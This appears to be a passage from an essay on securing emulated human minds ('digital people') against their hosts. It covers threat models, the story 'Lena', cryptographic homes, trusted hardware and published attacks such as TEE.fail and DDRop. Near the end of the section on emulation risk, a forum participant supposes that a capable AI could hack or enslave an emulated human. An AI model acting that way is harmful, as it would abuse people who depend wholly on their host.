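All these acts are so threatening because the digital person depends on the host. Chomanski borrows a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. A digital person with an adult's mind could meet all these conditions for life itself, and so be as dependent as a small child. Airline passengers are also helpless, but only for a few hours, and they chose to fly. Chomanski argues that creating digital people who are this vulnerable can be acceptable if institutions reliably stop others from exploiting them.

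Bradley and Saad list ten ways Emma's company wrongs her, from creating her for its own purposes to denying her any political voice. Their list and the cases above suggest what a home should protect.

| Interest | Argument for protecting it |
|---|---|
| Continued existence | Deleting a person who has diverged from every copy ends a life and destroys what no one can restore |
| Freedom from suffering | By the principle of analogy, pain in an emulation deserves the same concern as pain in the original |
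| A single timeline | Rewinding erases experience and makes refusal useless; forking brings a new person into the host's power |
| Control over pauses | A pause costs people their relationships and leaves their return to someone else |
| Truthful information | Emma's testers made her believe she had escaped, and she had no independent way to check |
| Control of one's own mind | Editing beliefs directly bypasses the person's reasons, as brainwashing does |
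| Privacy | The state S contains every thought, so monitoring it is more intrusive than watching anyone's behaviour |
| Contact and a way to leave | Confinement wrongs an innocent digital person as it wrongs an innocent prisoner |
| Pay and a political voice | Digital people would work and live under rules like anyone else, though a home cannot secure these without help from the law |

Bradley and Saad do not think their list is complete. A mind with an unusual history might be vulnerable to harms that no biological person could imagine, so a home should give its occupant a way to report harms its designers never considered.

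Most of these protections are ones a digital person might sometimes want to waive. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not always enough, because a host could design minds that agree to anything and then copy the most compliant ones. A digital person's agreement to be rewound or forked therefore counts for little unless the host could neither edit their wish to agree nor erase their earlier refusals.

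## What could be done to a digital person and what a secure home must prevent

Security engineers usually start with a threat model, which is a list of possible attackers, what they want and what they can do. Most threat models are meant to protect the computer's owner, but for a digital person that owner is the most dangerous attacker.

### Attackers and their motives

The host possesses the chips, so it starts with complete control. Even a host that means no harm can be dangerous. A bankrupt host might sell its disks with people still stored on them, and one dishonest employee might copy a file that everyone else was trying to protect.

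A thief who steals a snapshot and runs it hosts a second person. The original carries on as before and may never learn of the theft. The size of the file gives some protection for now. At 3 to 5 petabytes, it would take roughly three to five days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and a watchful network engineer ought to notice the transfer.

A state can order a host to hand over a digital person and forbid it to tell anyone. It can also pressure the companies that make the home's chips and software. An impersonator sends messages pretending to be a friend, a doctor or a court, but has no control over the machine. A malicious visitor may come at the digital person's invitation, then look for a fault in the home's software or try to talk the person into something harmful.

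Unpaid labour is the motive people discuss most, but it only makes sense if computing is cheap. At the $20,000 to $80,000 an hour estimated for current chips, nobody would enslave a digital clerk. Secrets can be worth much more than labour. Suppose a digital person knows a password that protects $10 million. A hundred ten-minute interrogations, each starting from the same snapshot, would take less than 17 hours of computing and cost about $330,000 to $1.3 million.

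Coercion might be profitable too. A kidnapper could threaten a copy to make its family send money, and could keep another copy after the family had paid. Cruelty needs no profit, so the price of computing may be the only limit on it. The main worry in *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the amateur newsletter Dragonsphere Report, is "hell simulations". The article calls for research and technical standards before anyone knows what an emulation will look like.

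### What control of the computer allows

The host stores the state S, supplies the input and runs the program C, so it has eight powers over the person. It can copy, rewind, pause or delete them. It can read S, which leaves no trace on an ordinary computer. It can edit S to change a belief or a mood, or edit C to change how the person learns and feels from then on. It can also change the person's speed by running C more or less often, and falsify their surroundings by choosing the input.

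Most of these powers require no knowledge of neuroscience. A technician can copy or pause a person as easily as any other set of files. Editing is harder, because someone would have to know which of 170 trillion synapses hold a particular belief. But a host that can rewind a person can also edit by trial and error, as the company does in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma.

Changing a digital person's speed can make other abuses worse. At five times human speed, probably about the limit for current designs, they would experience a year of solitary confinement in ten weeks. Slowing them down would not reduce what they experience, since they would still live through the same number of steps.

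Impersonators and visitors start with only the power to choose some of the person's input. A good home keeps them from gaining more power, for example by ensuring that no malformed message can give its sender access to S.

### A fictional case

"Lena", a short story that the writer qntm published online in 2021, takes the form of an encyclopaedia article. Its title comes from a photograph that image-processing researchers used for decades as a standard test picture. In the story, researchers scan the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate student, in 2031, and produce the first snapshot of a human brain that a computer can run. He takes part willingly, but other people later share the file without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control its use. By the time the article is written, his copies have lived for a total of more than 152 billion years.

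| Abuse in the story | Powers it needs |
|---|---|
| Laboratories and companies run one man's snapshot in vast numbers | Copy |
| Copies do menial work, such as operating vehicles and warehouse drones | Copy, control of the surroundings |
| Operators tell each copy that the year is 2033, because he cooperates best with that date | Falsify the surroundings |
| They found the best date by trying others on him | Copy or rewind |
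| They say that the biological Acevedo is alive and supports the work, although he is dead | Falsify the surroundings |
| Operators fast-forward less willing uploads through procedures that secure their cooperation | Change speed, falsify the surroundings |
| Heavily worked copies become mentally ill within a year or two, and operators can replace them with fresh ones | Copy, pause or delete |
| Researchers analyse the snapshot, and illicit modified versions circulate | Read, edit |

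Very little of this depends on editing Acevedo's mind. He cooperates because the snapshot was taken when he was in a good mood and looking forward to the experiments, and because the operators have learned which lies work. Each new copy hears those lies for the first time. Running him only as one continuous person, without copying or restarting him, would have prevented most of the abuse, even if the operators had kept lying to him.

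"Lena" is a useful test for a home, even though it is not a forecast, because every abuse in the table follows from powers that an unrestrained host would have. qntm followed the story with an essay saying that it isn't about uploading. In a 2022 thread on the forum MetaFilter, *I am just a science fiction writer*, one reader remarked that an earlier discussion there had concentrated on hypothetical uploads and barely touched on the story's commentary on the present.

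### Two rights

The AI researcher Paul Christiano refers to the story in *Secure homes for digital people*, an online post proposing that digital people have the right to control their own environment and sensations, and the right to a single timeline. He describes how cryptography and some special hardware might secure both rights, even against an adversary who has the person's code.

His ideal home is comfortable and private, and the occupant controls every detail. They choose whether to hear a message and how it appears, for instance by giving the sender an avatar. They can visit a virtual world that somebody else's server controls, while setting limits on what they experience there and keeping a quick way home. Nobody else can tamper with their mind or their simulated body. They can pause themselves for any length of time, or permanently. They have tamper-proof storage, and computers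 on which they can check signatures and hold encrypted conversations. They may fork, but they cannot force anyone to run the second copy.

The home would need little memory and computation compared with the person. A home that used ten terabytes of memory and ten trillion operations per second would add about 0.3% to the lowest estimate of a human emulation's memory and 0.003% to its arithmetic, although encrypting the whole system could take vastly more resources. This limited computing power would also stop the occupant from secretly running human victims on the home's own computers, because one human emulation needs about 30,000 times as many operations per second.

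These rights partly depend on each other. Even if one of Acevedo's copies could shut himself down permanently, the operators could load the previous day's snapshot and carry on, so the freedom to stop requires a single timeline. But someone with a single timeline and no control over their surroundings could still be lied to for their whole life.

Christiano writes as a competent adult planning his own home. His list would be less suitable for a child or someone in a psychotic state, who might use complete control over their own mind to damage it. A home that keeps out every attacker would also keep out a rescuer, unless the occupant had given someone a way in beforehand.

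### Requirements that someone could check

The table turns these two rights, and the interests they leave out, into requirements. Several of the tests use a dummy state, a stand-in file that contains no person, so that testing doesn't put anyone at risk. The last column covers cryptography running on ordinary computers.

| Requirement | Attack it answers | Evidence that a home meets it | Can cryptography meet it? |
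|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside can read the person's state | Reading memories, stealing secrets | Experts with full access to a test machine fail to recover a secret planted in a dummy state | Yes, if the method holds up |
| Nobody else can alter the state or the program | Editing beliefs, moods or values | The home refuses to run a dummy state after testers change one bit | Yes, if the method holds up |
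| Everything from outside passes through the home | Falsified surroundings, hostile messages | Independent experts review the code, and hostile test messages have no unintended effect | Partly: it cannot make visitors honest |
| Single timeline | Rewinding, unauthorised forks | An old snapshot of a dummy state will not run, and neither will a second copy | **No**: it also needs trusted hardware, a trusted outsider or possibly a quantum computer |
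| Reliable knowledge of the date | False dates, hidden pauses, changes of speed | Signed time messages from several independent sources agree | Partly: the host can delay or withhold messages |
| The person can stop | Forced continuation | A dummy occupant's order to stop takes effect, and no earlier snapshot runs afterwards | **No**: it also needs a single timeline |
| Continued running and contact with others | Pausing, slowing, isolation | Friends outside receive regular signed replies, and inspectors visit the host | **No** |
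| Survival | Deletion | Several independent hosts regularly show that they still hold an intact encrypted backup | **No**: it can reveal a loss but not prevent one |
| No readable copy exists elsewhere | Theft of a scan or an early version | Witnesses and custody records, which cannot be conclusive | **No** |

Encryption cannot stop a host from cutting the power. The best defence against deletion is to keep backups with hosts that are unlikely to fail or turn hostile at the same time, but somebody might use a backup to return the person to an earlier state. A home therefore must make backups unusable without the occupant's permission, while leaving some way to revive an occupant who can no longer give it. Those aims conflict, and the occupant would have to decide beforehand whom to trust in an emergency.

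The occupant cannot do all the checking, because a host that can edit S could give them a false memory of having tested everything and found it sound. So people outside have to examine the home before anyone moves in.

### Why protection must come before the host

Encryption does not protect a person from someone who already has a readable copy of them. Suppose a host receives a readable snapshot on Monday and installs a perfect home on Tuesday. The host can no longer read the thoughts of the person in the home, but it can still run Monday's snapshot in any surroundings it chooses, and the person who wakes up there has none of the home's protection. Christiano's procedure ends with distributing the protected version and "hopefully" destroying any unprotected ones.

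A person with a biological brain is exposed before the emulation starts running. The images of the brain are already a copy, and someone might be able to rescan any tissue that survives the imaging. The workers who correct the tracing software's errors also have to see parts of the brain. A laboratory could encrypt the images as they leave the microscope and show each worker only a few scattered blocks. That would reduce the risk from any one worker, but the computer that assembles the blocks would still need protection.

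Testing is a bigger problem. Engineers will want to look inside the first emulations to find out why they fail, as Emma's company does. This leaves behind a series of readable versions, the last of which may be almost identical to the person who moves into the home. A similar problem arises when developers create a digital person from scratch, because they know the initial state S[0]. A home can protect everything the person goes on to think and learn, but the developers could still start another person from that state.

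Christiano notes that a person could move into a home that doesn't guarantee a single timeline and add that guarantee later, once they trusted some piece of hardware. The guarantee would apply only from that point on. Anyone who had kept an older protected snapshot could still run it as often as they liked, though only inside the home.

### Encrypting from inside and from outside

A digital person who distrusted the host might try to protect themselves without outside help, by encrypting a diary on a virtual computer or even by building an encrypted world and moving into it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) argue in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* that the people running a simulation can defeat any such attempt. They discuss the possibility that our whole universe is simulated, but their argument applies equally to one person on one host's machines.

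1. Alice, a simulated scientist, wants to hide a message m. She picks a key k and runs an encryption program E on her virtual computer, which should give her c = E(k, m).
2. The message, the key and the virtual computer are all part of the state that the simulators store. They pause the simulation before E runs.
3. They send m and k to a circuit of their own that encrypts nothing, and read both. They can also feed different data, or a key of their choice, into the circuit that Alice built.
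4. They restart the simulation. Alice sees a convincing ciphertext and notices nothing.

Quantum encryption would not protect Alice. Simulators who used a quantum computer could not measure everything without ruining the simulation, and if they measured particles at random, careful experiments might detect unexplained noise. But Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think human thought is almost certainly classical. They cite an estimate that quantum coherence in the brain lasts at most about 10^-13 seconds, while the fastest processes in neurons take more than 10^-7 seconds. If so, her thoughts would consist of highly redundant classical information, which the simulators could copy without disturbing anything she could measure. If she tried to move into an encrypted world of her own, they could intercept her on the way and put her in a replica of it.

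The attack works because Alice's message exists in readable form on the simulators' hardware before she encrypts it. Sealing a person from outside removes that readable form. Somebody other than the host encrypts and signs S, hides the key in a small protected program called the controller, and only then gives both to the host. The host can still pause the computation and reroute any part of it, but its own circuits would receive only ciphertext or the scrambled inner workings of the controller. If the host substitutes its own state, the controller stops because the state has no valid signature. In Christiano's design, the worst the host can then do to the stored person is run several copies, rewind to old snapshots or end the run early. It also still chooses which messages to send in.

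The rerouting argument does not rule out secure homes, but a digital person who is already running unprotected cannot seal themselves, because the host could read them while they did it. They need help from someone with a computer that the host does not control. An occupant also cannot tell by looking around whether they are in the real home or in a replica run from an unprotected copy. They can only rely on what they believe about how others sealed them, and that belief could be false if a readable copy ever existed.

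The escape also works only if the controller can keep a key secret on a machine the host owns. Otherwise, the host is again in the same position as the simulators.

### Computer security and the danger of emulation

Poor computer security could endanger people who never become digital. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that much of the risk of emulation being catastrophic for society depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computing. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. One likely reason is that a thief who stole a data centre could fill it with loyal or coerced workers.

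They make a similar conditional argument about openness. Publishing the technology makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They see some reasons to expect that the computers can be kept secure, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

Attackers steal processor time. A news release from UC San Diego describes research on malware that mines Bitcoin on other people's computers. Alex Snoeren, one of the researchers, said that the practice could reinvigorate the malware industry if it became very profitable. But mining splits easily into separate jobs, whereas the parts of an emulated brain have to keep exchanging signals. If an emulation ran on scattered home computers that had to wait 20 milliseconds for one another at every simulated step of a tenth of a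 millisecond, one second of life would take more than three minutes. A thief who only wanted a victim could put up with that delay, but one who wanted useful work would need to take over a whole data centre or bribe someone who ran one.

A world could be partly secure, in that processor time might be easy to steal while minds were hard to steal. *Computing Under Occupation*, a paper on computer security, assumes that criminals already control some PCs. It considers what limited security those machines could still offer, and whether defenders could ruin the criminals' business as well as strengthen their own defences. Sealing could do both for digital people. Someone who broke into a host would get the chips and the encrypted files, but could not read the minds in them or edit them into obedient workers.

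The case for open development supports publishing software, but not people's brain scans. Publishing the home's code lets outsiders look for faults, and a well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Publishing the emulation program is risky while readable snapshots exist, because it helps a thief run a stolen one. In "Lena", publishing Acevedo's scan ruins his copies.

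Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. On current estimates, a data centre with a million H100-class chips could run 25 to 100 emulated people. If computing became a thousand times cheaper before the first scan was finished, the same money could run 25,000 to 100,000 copies of the person scanned. The argument therefore depends on which of the technologies needed for emulation arrives last. Sandberg later built a simple model that runs many random scenarios to estimate when emulation might appear and how quickly it could mature, with sufficient computing power as one of the conditions.

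Scanning now looks likely to take longer than computing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, argues that scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, a participant objected that both computing power and non-human AI might arrive well before emulation. A capable AI could then hack or enslave an emulated human fairly easily, which might make the paper's "The Attacker Always Wins" scenario even worse.

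The paper also predicts, less strongly, that emulation may be safer if scientists scan brains before they fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. Hosts who did not fully understand brains would find it harder to edit digital people but could still copy, pause or rewind them.

If digital people arrive early, the first of them could also lack secure homes, because protection multiplies the computing each person needs. For someone who needs 10,000 chips, even a tenfold overhead would raise the number to 100,000 when chips were scarcest. Christiano expects the overhead to fall enough for some digital people to use these methods, but probably never for most. Slow, expensive processors might give governments more time to adapt, but leave the few people running on them completely exposed to their hosts.

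## Choosing who holds the hardware

### Owning the machine

The simplest way for digital people to be safe from a host is to do without one and run on a computer in a building controlled by them or people they trust. Nobody else can then copy, pause or rewind them without breaking in. Christiano calls this "plan A". Biological people protect their brains in much the same way, by locking doors or running away.

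A digital person who held their own hardware would still need somebody, or a robot under their control, to guard the building, keep the cooling running and replace chips that fail. Anyone who does this work has the same opportunities to attack as a hostile host. Holding the hardware also gives no protection against an intruder who comes in over the network, and it stops helping once a thief has the machine. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks on the chips that are supposed to stop a thief from rolling back a laptop's security settings. These attacks make it possible to guess Windows login PINs by trying them all. An owner would therefore need to encrypt stored snapshots and keep the keys somewhere else.

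For now the main obstacle is size. One person might need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which would draw about 7 to 28 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling, and cost $175 million to $700 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Only a government, a large company or a billionaire could keep such a machine privately. If the requirement fell a thousandfold, a single server rack might be enough, and plan A would become realistic for many more people.

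Christiano guesses that most digital people would live in densely packed "cities" of computers, so that they could talk to the people they care about without long delays. At ordinary speeds, avoiding delays is a weak reason to move to such a city. A message from London to New York and back takes about 70 milliseconds, which someone running at five times human speed would experience as a third of a second, about the delay of an awkward phone call. Someone running a thousand times faster than a human would wait more than a minute for each reply, but no current design comes close to that speed. People are more likely to move into shared data centres because of cost, and there they would depend on somebody else's building, power and staff. Christiano expects people there would mostly rely on ordinary trust, without elaborate cryptography.

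### Trusting one host

A person who cannot own a machine can look for a host with good reasons to behave well. The large cloud companies protect their buildings thoroughly and have reputations to lose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a firmware security specialist who left Google for Apple in 2025, as saying that because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business," ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense.

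That reasoning applies to customers who can complain and leave. A digital person whose host cut them off from the outside could do neither, and the host's reputation would suffer only if somebody else noticed. A charity or a resident-owned cooperative would have less to gain from abusing residents than a company that sells their work.

Guards and reputation also do little against the host's own government. The Ritual engineer cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The engineer counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer probably overstates what these letters can obtain, because US law limits them to certain business records, but courts can issue broader orders that are just as secret. Under such an order, an honest host could hand over a digital person's state without the person's friends finding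 out.

### Dividing the work among several hosts

If three hosts each ran the same person and compared results, the others could detect a host that altered anything, because its results would no longer match theirs. But each host would also hold a complete readable copy of the person. The Ritual engineer says that in protected computing generally, adding operators makes tampering easier to detect but also makes secrets easier to steal.

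The hosts could instead each run a different part of the brain, so that none had all of it. This gives only limited protection, because the host with the visual cortex might still be able to work out what the person was looking at, and the one with the language areas might be able to follow their inner speech.

Secure multiparty computation is a stronger method, in which the hosts compute on data that none of them can read. Suppose a voltage in the model has the value 37, and all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock wraps round at 12. A program picks a random number, say 912, and gives it to host A. It gives host B 125, because 912 + 125 = 1,037, which wraps round to 37. Each host sees only a number that fits every possible voltage equally well. If a second value, 5, is split into 400 for A and 605 for B, each host can add its own two numbers. A gets 312 and B gets 730. These add up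 to 1,042, which wraps round to 42, the sum of 37 and 5, and neither host has learned either value.

Addition is easy this way, but the hosts must exchange messages to multiply two hidden values or check whether a neuron's voltage has passed its threshold. If the hosts are in the same city and a message's round trip takes one millisecond, even one exchange per 0.1-millisecond step would slow the person to a tenth of human speed, and comparisons usually take several exchanges. Hosts on different continents would be harder for one government to control, but a 70-millisecond round trip would slow the person to less than 1/700 of human speed.

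Multiparty computation also fails completely if all the hosts pool their numbers, and nobody outside would notice. It does make rewinding harder for a single host. If the hosts regularly replace their random numbers, an old number from A and a current one from B combine into nonsense, so all the hosts would have to rewind together. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an online essay, recommends secure computing infrastructure as the first protection for digital minds and distributed computing as the next, with multiparty computation as an extreme form of distributed computing.

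### Trusted hardware in an untrusted building

Trusted hardware lets someone use a host's machine without trusting the host's software or most of its staff. The main form today is the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside an ordinary processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing". Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software.

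*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how an outsider checks such a machine. If a friend outside held the key to a digital person's encrypted state, the procedure would run as follows.

1. **Isolated memory.** The processor sets aside memory for the home and blocks all other software from it. This includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the program with which a host manages its virtual machines.
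2. **Memory encryption.** The processor encrypts data before sending them to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor. Someone who reads the memory chips directly should find only ciphertext.
3. **Measurement.** As the home's software loads, the processor computes its hash, which will reveal any change the host has made.
4. **Remote attestation.** The friend sends a random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old answer. The processor signs a report that contains the number and the hash, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The friend compares the hash with that of the software which independent experts reviewed.
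5. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the friend sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The home then decrypts the person's state and starts running it.

The friend would have to repeat this for every machine. With eight graphics chips per server, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 servers, and the friend would also have to check the encrypted links between them.

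Attestation shows which program is running on what kind of chip, but not where the chip is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently divert a protected connection to a different machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented such attacks. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses to process private WhatsApp data.

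Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine should sign the unique identifier of its processor. A friend could then check that the chip is genuine and also that it belongs to a particular organisation, such as a hospital. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel's chips. But the proposal assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so it helps a digital person confirm that they are with the host they chose but does not protect them if that host is the attacker.

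### The cost on graphics chips

Human emulations would probably run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's recent ones can join a trusted execution environment. The best measurements of how much this protection slows them come from language models, because that is what customers run on these chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses on larger jobs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared identical jobs with and without protection on a server with eight newer B200 chips.

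| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a language model, well-configured software | About 1 to 3% |
| Running a language model, standard software settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training a language model on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

Almost all of the loss came from communication, since the chips calculate as fast as before but must encrypt what they send. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on Nvidia's H200, where the slowdown is large for small jobs and shrinks as the chip does more calculation per transfer. This is bad for an emulation, whose chips have to exchange signals at every step. Each command from the main processor to a B200 takes at least 12 microseconds longer under protection, and a real-time step lasts only 100 microseconds, so the added delay from ten separate commands would exceed the whole step. Programmers can avoid most of this delay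 by bundling commands in advance. In Asad and Grunseid's test program, bundling cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

The training figure is therefore probably a better guide to an emulation than the figure for running a model. A loss of 10 to 13% would add roughly $2,000 to $10,000 to each hour of a digital person's life at current prices, which is small next to the cost of the chips. The estimate could easily be too low, because a digital person would need more than a thousand servers and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also measured only speed and took the security for granted. Both work for Confidential.ai.

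Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but *CloakLM* (2026) states that on both generations of Nvidia chip the hardware only controls which programs may read this memory and leaves the contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every access too much. This access control may be enough against hostile software, but someone who could physically read the memory would find the person's state unencrypted. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, though, and is presumably harder to reach than a server's removable memory.

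### How trusted hardware has failed

In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks that used cheap equipment and physical access to a server to defeat the protection on Intel and AMD processors. One group developed Battering RAM, and the other developed WireTap and then extended it to newer machines as TEE.fail. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. KU Leuven and SecurityWeek describe Battering RAM, and the Ritual engineer gives the figures for WireTap. The researchers describe the other two attacks themselves in Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* (2026) and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026).

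| Attack | What the researchers compromised | Cost of equipment | Response of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Data inside Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Intel considers it out of scope but says that an optional mode on newer chips gives some extra protection |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, including the keys that sign attestations | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope |
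| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, including attestation keys; secret keys inside AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope; AMD plans no countermeasures |
| DDRop (2026) | Protected machines on Intel and AMD, with forged attestations on Intel TDX | Under $200 | Intel and AMD place it outside their threat models |

Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory, because a host with the key can sign a report claiming that the home is running safely on a genuine chip when it has no protection. The friend checks the report, finds nothing wrong and sends the key that decrypts the person's state. The TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical contents, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest level of trust. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran supposedly confidential programs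 without protection.

DDRop is especially relevant to rewinding. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the memory encryption on these processors keeps data secret but cannot verify that it is current, and their attack made protected machines keep using out-of-date data. A home on such a machine could be internally correct and still work from an old piece of the person's state.

In its published response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and advises customers to find out who holds the machines they rely on. Intel kept to this view in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says much the same. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the encryption circuits in chips it has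 already sold, and as of 2026, Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, a simple software patch will not stop DDRop either.

Some attacks need no physical tampering. As Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out, a protected virtual machine still shares physical hardware with its host. *SKYFALL*, made public in late 2026, lets the host's software recover data from inside protected machines on AMD processors. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports that a second attack, Mior, can also change a protected machine's memory and fake its attestation. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the server's start-up software, but a host already controls both. Researchers have demonstrated the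 attacks only in laboratories. Makers can often fix such weaknesses with updates, but a hostile host would not want to install them, so a friend should also check in each attestation that the updates are present.

According to the Ritual engineer, the blockchain networks that published a response to the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks either already controlled who could run their machines or started to. These networks had adopted trusted hardware largely to avoid trusting operators, but they ended up relying on knowing who the operators were.

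### A host with years of access

A burglar in a data centre has to get past guards, attach equipment to a running server and leave before anyone notices. The TEE.fail attack takes between three and about 15 minutes, depending on the account. The lower figure comes from a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Good guards can make even such a short attack very risky. But a hostile host employs the guards and could spend ten years on the attack.

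The host can take its time over an attack. It can buy identical chips and practise on them until the method works, even if that ruins many of them. It can also store encrypted copies of a person's state today and wait for somebody to discover a weakness. The host needs to succeed only once, because a single readable snapshot contains the whole person. If a laboratory publishes an attack in 2035, the host will already have the machines, and the person inside cannot move to safer ones unless the host cooperates.

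The hardware will also become obsolete during its occupant's lifetime. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and continue security updates into the early 2030s. Intel introduced SGX to its mainstream servers only about five years ago. A digital person who lived for a century might have to move to a new kind of trusted hardware a dozen times, and each time someone outside would have to check the new machines before releasing the keys.

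A government might be able to decrypt an emulated mind without attacking the hardware. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the basic secret keys of every processor they make. If they do, a state that could give orders to both the host and the chipmaker would have the encrypted data and the means to decrypt them. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Using hosts in several countries would not protect against it if each host held the whole person.

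### Devices that respond to tampering

Trusted execution environments are designed to keep secrets while someone examines the machine, whereas a tamper-responding module destroys its secrets when someone tries to open it. Banks use such modules, called hardware security modules, to protect their most important keys. In the stronger models, a fine mesh of conductors surrounds the electronics, and sensors detect unusual temperatures and voltages. A battery powers the memory that holds the key. Cutting the mesh makes the module erase the key before the intruder can reach it.

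This would make a patient host's work harder, because each failed attempt would erase the secret it was after. But existing modules are about the size of an expansion card and do modest amounts of computing. Nobody has enclosed thousands of GPUs in a protective mesh, and a sealed case would also trap the heat of chips that draw hundreds of watts each. A more practical design would put only the keys and a small checking program in the module. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* calls for research on using a small amount of secure hardware to protect a large amount of computation. The large computer outside the module would still have to work on the person's state, however, so the state must either stay encrypted during the computation or be readable there.

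Erasing the secret is also dangerous when it is the only key to a person. An earthquake, a flat battery or a technician's mistake could make their state permanently unreadable, and a host that wanted to kill them could drill into the box. The occupant would need a spare key elsewhere, perhaps divided among several friends so that none of them could use it alone. An attacker might then bribe or threaten those friends.

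Further improvements are some way off. Researchers are developing chips that regenerate their key from tiny accidental differences in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those differences. The Ritual engineer describes one such project as a four-year programme. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* suggests using hardware with open designs, from a variety of manufacturers, that inspectors could examine without damaging it. It also says that no physical object can be perfectly secure, so the realistic aim is to make breaking in too expensive.

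In reply to Christiano, one reader suggested a simpler approach, which is to load a person into a dedicated chip and then blow a fuse that permanently stops anyone outside from writing to its memory. The person could still learn, because the chip's own rules would change the memory from within, but the host could no longer edit their beliefs or load an old snapshot into that chip. However, a host that can read the memory can copy the person to an ordinary computer, where the fuse has no effect. Blocking all reading as well would make backups impossible. The chip could instead require the person's consent before letting anyone read it, but the person would then need to know that the copy was going to another safe chip. Remote attestation is meant to verify this, though a host with a stolen attestation key could forge the proof.

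The fuse would also prevent a doctor from repairing a fault in the emulation, and the person could not move to new hardware when the chip wore out unless somebody could read it. The chip must still accept sensory input, so the host could still lie to the person.

### Comparing the options

On the evidence so far, trusted hardware is worth adding to a trustworthy host but cannot replace one. It should stop a curious employee who has no physical access, a thief who takes a disk and possibly an intruder who takes over the host's software. No current chip should be counted on to do more than delay a hostile host that has time to attack it. A cautious digital person would therefore choose the building and its owner first, then ask for attestation, keep keys in tamper-responding modules controlled by someone other than the host, and plan for when the chips are no longer safe.

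| Option | Whom one must trust | Cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine in one's own building | Guards, repair staff and suppliers | $175 million to $700 million a year for the chips at current rental prices | A burglary or seizure would usually be obvious; an intrusion over the network might not be |
| One trusted host | The host, its staff and its government | Rent for the chips | Perhaps only through a whistleblower or a court case |
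| Several hosts using multiparty computation | Enough of the hosts not to collude | Extra hardware, and at best a tenth of human speed with hosts one millisecond apart | Collusion would leave no sign; extra checks could reveal altered results |
| Trusted execution environment with an untrusted host | The chipmaker, and everyone who can touch the machine | About 1 to 13% in well-configured tests on eight GPUs; unknown for thousands | A failed attestation would reveal changed software; a forged one would look normal |
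| Tamper-responding module for the keys | The module's maker and the holders of spare keys | Small for keys alone; no module can hold a whole emulation | A detected break-in would erase the key and stop the person; an undetected one would leave no sign |
| Chip with write access fused off | The chipmaker, and everyone who can read the chip | Unknown, because nobody has built one for a mind | Copying would leave no sign |

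## Running a mind on encrypted data

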